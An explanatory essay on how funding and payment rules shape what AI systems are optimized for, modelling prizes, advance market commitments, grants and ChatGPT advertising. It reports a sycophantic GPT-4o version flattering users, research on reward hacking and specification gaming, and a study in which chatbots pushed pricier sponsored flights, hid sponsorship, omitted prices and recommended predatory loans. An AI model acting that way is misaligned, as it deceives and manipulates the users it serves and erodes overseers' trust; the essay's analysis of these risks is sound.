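# How prizes, advance market commitments, grants and advertising shape what AI systems are optimized for

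## How a payment rule becomes an AI system's objective

Developers train most modern AI systems by choosing a number that represents good performance and using an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the system to raise it. The system's objective is whatever raises that number. The people in a company or laboratory who choose the objective need money to keep working, and whoever supplies it usually follows a payment rule, which sets what a developer must do or show to be paid and how much it receives. Every payment rule includes a performance measure, the quantity on which payment depends, such as clicks, a test score or the number of vaccine doses delivered.

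Companies rarely train an AI system directly on the payment rule. Someone pays the company when a certain event occurs, and the company tracks an internal metric that it expects to rise and fall with its income. Engineers choose training signals or product versions with that metric in mind, and the system ends up doing whatever scored well. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT is a good example of these steps because both OpenAI and journalists have published a lot about how one version of it went wrong.

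### The chain in one chatbot

In the spring of 2025 ChatGPT carried no advertising. Its income came from individual subscribers and businesses, and OpenAI also needed billions from investors for chips, data centres and salaries. Individual subscribers paid every month unless they cancelled. Since early 2026 advertisers have also paid for ads shown under answers to users on the free and cheapest plans, and their payments depend on narrower events. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, the company bills for views or for valid clicks. An advertiser can have the ad system optimize for purchases, but under click billing it still pays for each click. The event a payer wants can therefore differ from the event that triggers payment.

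Renewals arrive too slowly, and depend on too many other things, for an engineer to use them to compare two versions of a model, so companies track something quicker. New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that in early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT by the hour, day, week and month. This was controversial because OpenAI's researchers were used to judging their work by how impressive a demonstration was. By April 2025, the rate at which users came back daily or weekly had become an important measure for the company.

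In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people got done what they came for. It said it also watches whether they return, because that shows the product is useful, and that people ChatGPT helps will want to subscribe for the long run. The company has also set usage targets, including a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, which it missed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

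The next step is the training signal. A chatbot starts as a model trained on a very large collection of text to predict the next word. Engineers tune it on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of what goes into the score, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's written rules for model behavior), and whether users like it. The relative weight of each signal also affects the result. For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, engineers added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

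The metric can also shape the model without being used in training, if the company uses it to choose which version to release. OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the April update, kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and had samples of users compare those in an A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI released HH.

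HH flattered users. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it answered that the idea "has potential". OpenAI said the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. The company began to withdraw the update on April 28, three days after the release. It explained that several changes, each of which had looked good alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That is probably an improvement, but long-term satisfaction is still a measure of how pleased the customer is.

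OpenAI and employees who disagreed with its decision have documented the later links in this episode well, but the evidence for the earlier links is weaker. Neither account shows that OpenAI added the thumbs signal to earn more, and no advertiser was paying for anything in ChatGPT at the time. A company that depends on subscriptions and growth can evidently end up training for approval, which is a reason not to attribute every such case to advertising.

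Advertising adds a payer whose interest differs from the user's. *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic's post on why its assistant Claude would stay free of ads, gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would go through the possible causes, while one funded by ads would also consider whether the conversation is a chance to sell something. Anthropic argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would push a company towards increasing time spent and return visits, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest. Its rival OpenAI has also written that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked.

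### Four payment rules

In the advertising model, advertisers pay for users' attention or purchases, and users pay little or nothing. For example, a shoe company might pay for each click on an ad below a chatbot's advice on marathon training.

An inducement prize is a reward that a sponsor announces in advance for whoever first or best meets a stated goal. The advance announcement distinguishes it from prizes for past achievement, as the National Academies' workshop report *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020) explains. In 1996, for example, the XPRIZE Foundation offered $10 million to a non-government team that could send a reusable crewed craft on a suborbital spaceflight.

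An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise to buy or subsidize a product that does not yet exist, if it meets set specifications. In the standard example, cited in the Belfer Center's *Using Advance Market Commitments for Public Purpose Technology Development*, five countries and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to a new vaccine. The Belfer Center, a policy research centre at Harvard, considers the risk in an AMC similar to that in a prize, but says an AMC brings a longer commitment to buy and gets the product to actual users.

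A grant pays for work before anyone knows the result. A ministry that funds three years of research on speech recognition for a minority language spends the money whether or not the software works.

Economists call grants push funding. They call money paid only for a result, as with a prize or an AMC, pull funding. If a project fails, the funder bears the loss under a grant, while under a prize the loss falls on the contestants, who must fund their own work in the meantime. At the National Academies workshop, the economist Philip Brookins worried that the losers' unpaid effort might discourage people from entering.

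The payment rules also differ in the length of the chain from payment to training signal. A click on an ad is several decisions away from anything a training algorithm sees. If a prize goes to the best score on a test, the payment trigger, the metric and the training signal can all be nearly the same number, and the developer can optimize for it directly. An AMC pays only when a product meets a specification and buyers purchase it, so its chain runs through buyers. With a grant there may be hardly any chain, since the funder has already paid and the researchers can choose the objective themselves, within whatever they promised in the application. A short chain helps when the measure is good, but it leads the developer to the wrong objective faster when the measure is bad.

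Researchers call it specification gaming when a system or its builders score well on a measure without delivering what it was meant to represent. HH is an example, because a thumbs-up was supposed to indicate a helpful answer but was easier to get through flattery. This can happen without bad intent. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted a sycophantic model, and the company's guidelines explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

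### Where the chain breaks

A payment rule is one of several influences on what an AI system is optimized for. A lab can train on signals that have little to do with its revenue, as OpenAI does when it rewards correct and safe answers alongside popular ones. A lab can also promise to limit the influence of revenue. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI pledged that ads would not influence answers and that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. In writing about the Model Spec, it also describes a commitment to optimize answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. If OpenAI keeps these promises, advertisers will not affect the wording of answers. But the advertising principles do not mention return visits, and each time a user on a free plan comes back, OpenAI has another chance to show an ad.

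Staff sometimes stop a payment rule from becoming an AI system's objective, too. In 2020 OpenAI supplied the language model behind Replika, an app for making chatbot companions. Some employees warned that emotionally vulnerable people were coming to depend on it, while others thought adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content, though by late 2025 it planned to allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT. In April 2025 the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried a new version, called HH, before release and found that it felt off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so the team had only its impression to set against favourable metrics, and OpenAI released HH despite the team's concern. The company has since said that it will block a release on such qualitative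 grounds even when the A/B tests look good.

Law and reputation work more bluntly. At the time of the HH release, OpenAI was searching conversations for child exploitation material, as the law required, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before taking his life, sued the company. By that November it faced five wrongful-death suits, and it had started to look for discussions of suicide and to alert parents. The lawsuits don't account for all of this, since OpenAI's safety staff were already working on the problem. Reputation also had an effect, as OpenAI reversed the change its A/B tests had supported after about two days of public mockery.

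Competition can weaken or strengthen the link between a payment rule and what an AI system is optimized for. Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's advertising plans to concentrate on improving ChatGPT against Google's Gemini. The same rivalry also increased the company's focus on usage. Two months earlier, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, had told staff that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users, and had linked to a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Low (2025) reposted, Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst problems of training on user feedback and could now benefit from it, and one person who worked on the model described the benefit as a "wow" bump in daily users.

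It is therefore risky to infer from an AI system's behaviour that whoever paid for the system wanted that behaviour. For example, TechRadar reported that OpenAI was cutting down on "teaser-style phrasing" in ChatGPT's answers after a user backlash. The phrasing may have been meant to prolong conversations, but it could equally have come from user ratings or from the example answers used in training, without anyone considering revenue.

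### Better than advertising, by what measure?

Would prizes, advance market commitments and grants bring the objectives of AI systems closer to social value than advertising does? Social value is the total benefit of a system to its users and everyone else, minus all its costs, whether or not anyone pays for the benefit. An answer that stops someone from combining two dangerous medicines is worth a great deal to that person and spares a hospital some work, but it may earn the developer no more than a soup recipe would. Economists have formal models of this gap between what a payer measures and what is socially valuable.

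A comparison of payment rules can easily be biased unintentionally, because each rule looks good on its own performance measure. Advertising comes out ahead on views and clicks, which people have worked for years to raise. Prizes come out ahead on test scores, and advance market commitments on units delivered. The comparison therefore needs a measure that doesn't come from any of the rules being compared.

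Revenue is not a neutral substitute for social value, because no price captures benefits such as the protection a vaccinated person gives to neighbours who paid nothing. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about AI research, using the phrase "goal lottery" for cases where incentives or luck lead a field to adopt goals that lack scientific, engineering or social merit. Their examples are defining progress in terms of economic value and racing for top scores on popular benchmarks. They recommend pursuing many specific goals and involving more kinds of people in setting them. That is sensible, but it makes it harder to add social value up into a single total.

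The economic historian Zorina Khan raised a more basic objection at the National Academies workshop. Prizes leave decisions about value to administrators and panels, she said, in arrangements that lack transparency and have no process for correcting mistakes. In her view, the most valuable prize is success in the marketplace. If she is right, a funder who replaces advertising with prizes may only be swapping one fallible measure for another. But Khan acknowledged that prizes work best for activities the market does not drive, so her objection is strongest where AI products already sell well and much weaker where the people who would benefit can't pay.

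Advertising also deserves credit for helping to fund free access to ChatGPT, which more than 1.2 billion people use each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. A brilliant system can win a prize, but it produces very little social value if it reaches nobody.

Some measures of how an AI product affects its users don't determine anyone's pay. For example, in late 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users about their well-being, and did the same with 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Unhappy people may use chatbots more, so the finding doesn't settle whether heavy use caused these outcomes. Judged by return visits, however, the heaviest users would be among the product's greatest successes.

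## Measuring the gap between what is paid for and what is valuable

A company can easily count return visits, but it can't easily measure whether its users are better off. Economists studied this problem long before chatbots, in jobs where an employer sees only part of the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) uses schoolteachers as its example. Supporters of paying teachers by their students' test scores expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers paid by test scores to drill the basic skills that standardized exams test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In older models of incentive pay, the worker had a single task, so pay could change only how hard the person worked. When there are several tasks, pay also affects how workers divide their attention among them.

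"Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts" (Baker, 2002) helped establish the use of an angle to measure the mismatch between a performance measure and the real goal. "Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks" (Budde, 2006) sets out the algebra, and a simplified version is enough to compare payment rules.

### Effort, payment and surplus

Suppose a developer divides effort among several activities, with the amounts listed in a vector e. Effort costs the developer |e|²/2, half the sum of the squared amounts, so each extra unit of an activity costs more than the last. A second vector, v, lists the worth of one unit of each activity to users and everyone else, with a minus sign for harm. The total worth is v·e, the sum of the products of matching entries. Social value in this model is the surplus, which is the total worth minus the developer's cost.

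The payer can't observe v·e, so it pays a rate p per point of an observable performance measure g·e, where g lists how much a unit of each activity raises the measure. The developer's profit is p(g·e) − |e|²/2. Activity i contributes p·gᵢ·eᵢ − eᵢ²/2, which is largest when eᵢ = p·gᵢ, so e = pg. The developer therefore works on each activity in proportion to its effect on the measure, regardless of v.

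With e = pg, the surplus is p(g·v) − p²|g|²/2. The payment does not appear because it only moves money from the payer to the developer. If g·v is positive, the surplus rises with p until p = (g·v)/|g|², then falls, reaching zero at twice that rate and becoming negative beyond it. The maximum surplus is (g·v)²/(2|g|²), or |v|²cos²θ/2, where θ is the angle between g and v.

When g and v point the same way, the cosine of the angle between them is 1 and the surplus reaches its maximum, |v|²/2. When they are at right angles, the best rate is zero. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, writes the best rate as the product of scale, |v|/|g|, and alignment, cos θ. Adjusting the rate can correct for scale, since a measure that rises ten times as fast needs a tenth of the rate, but it cannot correct for poor alignment.

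### An AI assistant with four activities

Suppose a company that builds an AI assistant can spend effort on answer quality, habit-forming features, reliability checks and gaming the measure. Let v = (3, −1, 2, 0), so that a unit of work on answers is worth 3 to society, a unit of habit-forming design does 1 of harm, and gaming achieves nothing. The best possible effort is v itself, where the −1 represents work that makes the product easier to put down. That effort is worth 14 and costs 7, for a surplus of 7.

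Each payment rule below has an assumed g.

| Payment rule | g | Best rate | Surplus at best rate | Surplus at p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | (1, 2, 0, 0) | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1.5 |
| Kinder advertising measure | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Test-score prize | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Test-score prize, gameable | (1, 0, 0, 2) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| AMC that also pays for reliability | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2.5 | 6.25 | 4 |
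| The same AMC, gameable | (1, 0, 1, 2) | 0.83 | 2.08 | 2 |

In the advertising row, habit-forming features raise the measure twice as much as better answers do. At p = 1, the developer puts 1 unit of effort into answers and 2 into habit-forming features. Society gains 3 from the answers and loses 2 from the habit-forming features, and the effort costs 2.5, so the surplus is −1.5. At p = 0.2 there would be a small positive surplus, but advertisers pay what a customer is worth to them, and nothing makes that price approach 0.2.

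The test-score prize does far better as long as nobody can game the score. If a unit of gaming adds 2 points, which is plausible given how contestants behave in real competitions, the highest possible surplus falls from 4.5 to 0.9. The sponsor may not notice the gaming, and if it kept paying the old rate of 3, it would get 3 units of work on answers and 6 of gaming, for a surplus of −13.5.

The advance market commitment comes closest to 7 because its target product profile, the list of requirements a product must meet, includes reliability, but it pays nothing for removing habit-forming features.

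All of these vectors are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, so the table doesn't estimate anything about real products. At the best rates, the clean prize beats the kinder advertising measure, but at p = 1 they tie. If developers can game both the prize and the AMC, the kinder advertising measure beats both. The ranking depends on the measure and on how strongly the funder pays for it, not on the name of the mechanism, so an argument for prizes or AMCs has to establish an advantage in the measure or the payment rate.

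A measure can correlate highly with the goal even when the angle between them is large. Gibbons gives the example of earnings and share prices, which can move together because the business cycle affects both, yet a manager paid on earnings will still neglect the long term. Similarly, a chatbot's return visits and its usefulness might both climb for years because the underlying models keep improving. The company could infer little from that about what happens when its engineers start working to raise return visits.

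### When activities compete for attention

In the example, work on answers doesn't make reliability checks harder. Gibbons points out that this simplification excludes a potentially important case, in which activities compete for the same attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom built their main results on that case. They assume that people willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus and don't mind how they divide it, so on a fixed wage they divide it as the employer asks. Once the employer pays even a little for one task and nothing for another, the worker gives all their attention to the first. If the neglected task is essential, the best bonus is zero, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk.

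"Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" explains why home remodelling contracts so rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. The homeowner can check the date but can't easily measure courtesy or attention to detail, which the contractor might neglect to earn the bonus.

An AI company has limited engineers and chips, so this is probably the more realistic case. A prize for test scores could take people off reliability work they would otherwise have done, and the 4.5 in the table would then be too generous. Holmstrom and Milgrom also note that an employer can encourage a task by restricting competing tasks or paying less for them. OpenAI's pledge not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT is such a restriction.

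In his Nobel lecture, Holmstrom (2018) said that it is typically best to avoid strong financial incentives inside firms, citing the scandal at the bank Wells Fargo. But *Carrots that Look Like Sticks* (Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues, 2012) suggests that piece-rate pay can improve even the work nobody measures. According to the summary in Organizations and Markets' *A New Approach to Multitask Agency Problems* (2012), workers take the scheme as a sign that the employer is good at monitoring in general. That could apply to a company facing a funder that audits its claims, but less obviously to a training algorithm, which responds to whatever score it receives.

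### Where a grant fits

A grant doesn't pay for results, so p = 0 and the model predicts no effort. Researchers do work on grants, partly because their results affect their next job and their next application. Gibbons describes a 1982 model by Holmstrom in which employers use a person's output to estimate ability, and competition for able people then raises that person's future pay. This gives the person an incentive to work even without an incentive contract.

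A career therefore has its own g and p, both set by the research profession. If hiring committees look mainly at benchmark scores, g is (1, 0, 0, 0), and at p = 1 a grant yields a surplus of 2.5, the same as the test-score prize. If careful reliability work also wins jobs, g is (1, 0, 1, 0) and the surplus is 4. A funder who wants the larger surplus has to change what the profession rewards or choose researchers who already care about reliability.

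The strength of this incentive also varies over a career. In the two-period version, it equals the weight employers put on the latest result, discounted because the reward comes later. That weight is large for a newcomer, whom employers know little about, and shrinks as the person's record grows. So people tend to work too hard early on and not hard enough near the end.

### Risk, thresholds, learning and motives

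The model leaves out risk. Budde's fuller version multiplies the surplus by |g|²/(|g|² + rσ²), where r is the developer's dislike of risk and σ² is the random variation in the measure. If rσ² = 2 for every rule in the table, the clean prize falls from 4.5 to 1.5 and the kinder advertising measure only from 2.5 to 1.8, so their order reverses. Using the same σ² for every rule probably overstates the prize's surplus, since a good entrant can win nothing in a contest. Budde also shows that the angle can mislead when doing one task makes another easier. In his example, this raises the share of the best possible surplus that a measure secures from half to three quarters.

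Real prizes often pay one winner, or anyone who passes a threshold, rather than a steady rate per point. Gibbons notes that a worker who has passed a threshold has no reason to continue, and that thresholds invite manipulation. Division managers at the food company Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose on the previous year, and they delivered steady growth by shifting the timing of shipments and paying early for services. A contestant who is hopelessly behind or safely ahead also has little reason to work.

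Learning matters because g can change. Contestants may need a year to discover a loophole in a test, and during that year the fourth entry of g rises from 0 to 2 while the rate stays the same.

The developer's motives may matter most. Suppose it cares half as much about v·e as about its own profit. Its effort becomes pg + v/2, and the surplus from advertising at p = 1 rises from −1.5 to 3.25. With no payment, the same developer would produce a surplus of 5.25, so advertising still lowers the surplus, although a company without income couldn't pay for the effort. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau, 2026) finds that firms do best when they hire managers who favor whatever the firm measures poorly. The firm can then pay strongly for what it measures well and rely on the managers to protect the rest. The OpenAI team that thought HH felt off before its release had preferences of this kind, but it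 lacked the authority to stop the launch.

### Optimizing an AI system for an incomplete objective

The examples so far concern companies responding to payment, but related results exist for AI systems themselves. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a system whose objective includes only some of the things people care about, in a world where more of one thing eventually means less of another. In its example, a content recommender affects ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers include only the first two in the objective because the others are harder to measure. As the system optimizes this objective, overall utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. Utility is highest when each attribute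 is 5, for a total of 20. If no attribute can go below zero, pushing the two measured ones to their limit gives about 7.1 each and leaves diversity and well-being at zero, for a total of 14.1.

Their general theorem gives a worse result. If moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute the objective omits can fall a long way, then optimizing any fixed incomplete objective eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level. In the four-activity example, neglected work stays at zero. Under the theorem's conditions, the system takes resources away from what the objective omits, so something that was fine at the start can deteriorate.

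The strength of optimization matters as well as its direction, as with the payment rate. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on imperfect rewards in small artificial worlds and used an angle to measure how far each reward was from the true one. In 19.3% of the experiments, more optimization first raised the true reward and then lowered it. They drew the rewards at random, so little can be inferred from this figure about how often the same thing would happen in commercial systems. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that, under certain conditions, an extremely capable AI pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Limiting the AI's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces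 something valuable, much as the best rate p does for an imperfect measure.

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI training. They argue that the problem grows when a system can use tools, because the developer has to check how the tools work together. Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so evaluation covers a shrinking share unless its budget grows about as fast as the number of pairs. They left experiments to future work. They also argue that compressing everything into a single overall score makes the problem worse. That doesn't follow in the simpler model above, where one score with g = v would secure the full 7, though such a score is hard to find.

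Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to forbid the system from changing anything its objective leaves out. The other is to revise the objective at regular intervals to cover whatever currently matters most. In their model, revision works if the system wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than people can react, and combining the two remedies leads to the best outcome. A funder could copy the first by setting minimum standards for qualities it doesn't pay for. Revision is harder to reconcile with pull funding, because companies invest their own money in pursuing a prize or an AMC only if they trust the sponsor not to change the rules.

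## Advertising, subscriptions and the race for market leadership

AI companies already earn far more from advertisers, subscribers and business customers than from any prize or purchase commitment. Critics worry most about advertising, although so far it brings in only a small part of the companies' revenue.

### How advertisers pay

An advertiser can pay each time its ad appears (an impression, usually priced per thousand), each time someone clicks on it, or only when a click leads to a purchase or sign-up (a conversion). An advertiser that pays for impressions bears the risk that people ignore the ad. If it pays for conversions, the platform bears that risk, along with the risk that the advertiser's website is too poor to turn clicks into purchases or sign-ups.

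In May 2026, OpenAI added bidding per click and a tool that lets businesses buy ads without a salesperson (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). By the end of August, most campaigns used click bidding or bidding that aims at an outcome such as a purchase, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's help page for advertisers suggests starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click and describes the sale as a relevance-weighted second-price auction. In the textbook version of this auction, the platform multiplies each bid by the chance that the user will click. Suppose a shoe shop bids $5 a click and the system expects 1% of users to click its ad, while a running club bids $3 and the system expects 2%. The shop's bid is worth 5 cents per showing and the club's is worth 6, so the club wins. The club pays $2.50 a click, the price at which its bid would be worth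 the same 5 cents as the shop's.

This weighting gives users some protection, because an ad that everyone ignores loses to one that people want to look at. But a click measures curiosity, and the auction doesn't account for whether the person is later glad to have bought the product. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that OpenAI uses a custom language model to interpret what the user wants across several turns of conversation and to run the auction.

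Advertising can change a chatbot's behaviour in two ways. The company can put sponsored material in or next to the answers, or it can train the chatbot so that people stay longer and come back more often. Both can raise income when advertisers pay per click, because income then equals visits, times ads per visit, times the share of ads that people click, times the price of a click. Sponsored material inside an answer would probably raise the share of ads clicked, and training for return visits would raise the number of visits.

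### The economic case for ads

Economists worked out the welfare effects of advertising on radio and television, where audiences also paid nothing. The standard treatment is Anderson and Coate's *Market Provision of Broadcasting* (2005). Stations attract viewers with programmes and sell advertisers access to them, and each ad annoys the viewer but benefits the advertiser. Anderson and Coate found that the market can produce too many ads or too few.

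A simplified version shows why. Suppose a platform that shows each user *a* ads can charge advertisers 10 − *a* cents for each one, because the keenest advertisers buy first. Its income per user is *a*(10 − *a*), which is highest at 5 ads. Each ad also annoys the user by *k* cents, so an extra ad is worth showing only if the advertiser values it at more than *k*. The best number for society is therefore 10 − *k*. If *k* is 2, the best number is 8 and the platform shows too few ads, but if *k* is 8, the best number is 2 and it shows too many. The platform shows 5 in both cases because annoyance doesn't reduce its income unless users leave. When users can easily switch to a rival, the platform has to show fewer ads, which helps if ads are a great nuisance and does harm if they aren't. This is how Anderson and Coate find that a monopoly can sometimes serve society better than competition.

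They also found that letting stations charge viewers can reduce total welfare, and this is the best argument for advertising in chatbots. A price excludes people who would benefit from the product, but by less than the price. Suppose 100 people value a chatbot at amounts spread evenly from nothing to $20 a month, and serving each of them costs $1 a month. At a price of $8 a month, 60 people subscribe. They value it at $14 on average, so the total gain is 60 × (14 − 1), or $780 a month. If the chatbot is instead free, with ads that each user would pay $2 a month to avoid and that are worth $3 a month per user to advertisers, 90 people use it. They value it at $11 on average, so the total gain is 90 × (11 − 2 − 1 + 3), or $990 a month.

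I could make the example come out the other way, of course, and so could anyone; what matters is which assumption does the work.

The example counts what advertisers will pay as a benefit to society, as Anderson and Coate do, which is reasonable if ads tell people about things they want. But if the ads also steer people into bad purchases that cost each user $4 a month, all 90 users stay because they don't notice the cost, and the total falls to $630, below the subscription's total.

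Chatbots also differ from television because every answer uses computing power, while another viewer costs a station nothing. Without ads, a company may still offer free access rather than put up a paywall. In the same example, this would reach all 100 people and yield $900, provided that someone, such as subscribers on better plans, covered the $100 it costs to run the chatbot. ChatGPT worked roughly like that until February 2026, and Claude still does. The case for ads is therefore strongest if they pay for free access that the company would otherwise cut.

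### ChatGPT's ads in late 2026

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), logged-in adults see ads on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the US, while more expensive plans have no ads. OpenAI doesn't show ads to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18, or near topics such as health, mental health or politics. It chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past reactions to ads, and gives advertisers only totals, such as views and clicks. By the end of August the ads ran in over 40 countries, and OpenAI has since added more.

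People on the free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. The share who take that offer would roughly measure *k*, the nuisance cost in the example above.

OpenAI promises to label ads and place them apart from the answer, which any user can check by looking. It also promises that ads won't influence the answers. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that users can't check this second promise because they have no access to the training data or the tuning. An outside researcher could partly test it by comparing the answers that free users get with ads on and with ads off, but the comparison would miss any bias that training had put into the model for everyone.

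In March, OpenAI reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. These are the company's own metrics and can only capture effects that users notice.

OpenAI's ad business reached an annualized revenue rate of $1 billion by August 31. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. An annualized rate scales revenue from a short period up to a full year, so a figure from the biggest online shopping day is a poor guide to the months after it. In April, according to The Daily Upside, OpenAI expected to earn $2.5 billion from ads in all of 2026.

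Even $3 billion a year in ad revenue comes to only $2.50 for each of the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week. At $3 a click, that is less than one click a year. The figure is higher for people who see ads, since many users never do, but a Go subscriber pays $96 a year. Axios (2026) reports that the advertising company WPP Media expects ads in generative AI to bring in $100 billion worldwide by 2030. To approach that, AI companies would have to increase visits, ads per visit, clicks or prices many times over.

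OpenAI says it won't chase attention. Its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told AdExchanger that consumers want usefulness and that OpenAI wants its ads judged by whether they help people get things done. Usefulness would be a better measure than time spent, if OpenAI can find a way to bill advertisers on that basis.

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would carry no ads. Besides the engagement argument, it said that an appreciable portion of conversations with Claude are sensitive or deeply personal, and that the user, not an advertiser, should initiate commercial interactions. It conceded that opt-in ads might avoid some of the problems, and said that it might revisit the policy but would do so openly. It also said that advertising incentives tend to expand as companies build them into revenue targets.

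Events since then give that prediction some support. In January OpenAI planned to test ads at the bottom of answers. In September it began testing Sponsored Agents, business-run chatbots that users can talk to after clicking an ad (OpenAI, *Reimagining advertising with AI*). In October, *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reported a test of ads that appear while ChatGPT is working on a request. Neither format changes ChatGPT's answers, so OpenAI has kept to its pledge as written. But showing ads during the wait slightly weakens the company's incentive to make answers faster.

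### Experiments with sponsored answers

The best evidence on what happens when advertising does get into the answers comes from *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study at Princeton and the University of Washington. It tested 23 language models in seven situations where the interests of a company and its customer conflict. In most tests, the model ran a flight-booking service, and its standing instructions asked, but did not require, it to favour certain airlines that paid the service a commission. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer, and drew the sponsoring airlines at random so that a model's preference for a brand couldn't affect the result.

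| Situation | Choice that favours the company | How often models made it |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal flights, the sponsored one nearly twice the price | Recommend the sponsored flight | Grok 4.1 Fast 83%, GPT-5.1 50%, Claude Opus 4.5 28% |
| Customer asks for an unsponsored airline | Bring up the sponsored one | Grok 4.1 Fast 100%, GPT-5.1 with reasoning about 94% |
| Model describes both flights | Describe the sponsored one more warmly | Grok 4.1 Fast 95%, Claude Opus 4.5 0% |
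| The airline is a sponsor | Leave this out | 65% on average |
| The sponsored flight costs more | Leave out the price | 21% on average |
| Maths problem the model can solve itself | Promote a paid study service as well | Gemini 3 Pro 31% |
| A harmful service, such as a predatory loan, fits the request | Recommend it | GPT-5.1 71% |

The rates for warm descriptions, hidden sponsorship and missing prices count only the cases where the model mentioned the sponsored flight. In the first situation, 18 of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. No model lied outright about a flight's features. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the least likely to push the sponsored flight, but when it mentioned one, it hid the sponsorship about 98% of the time.

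Wu and colleagues also found that models recommended the sponsored flight to better-off customers 64% of the time and to poorer ones 49%. This gap might look like consideration for poorer customers, or like a seller's judgment of who can pay. When the customer could afford only the cheaper ticket, models still recommended the more expensive one about 21% of the time.

To separate the motives, the researchers gave the models figures for the customer's wealth, from $400 to $200,000, and for the commission, at 1%, 10% or 20%. They then fitted this equation to each model's choices:

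log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β(*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + γ*rc*ₛ

Here *c*ₛ and *c*ₙ are the prices of the sponsored and unsponsored flights, *w* is the customer's wealth and *r* is the commission rate. β measures how strongly the choice responds to the customer's loss, γ measures how strongly it responds to the company's gain, and α is the tendency to recommend the sponsored flight regardless of either. Most models had a substantial α and responded to the customer's loss, but less consistently to the commission. For Gemini 3 Pro, β was 2.57 and γ only 0.01. Some models already recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could not increase the rate much. Still, much of the bias seems to have come from the instruction to favour sponsors and not from the size of the commission, so capping commissions might not remove it.

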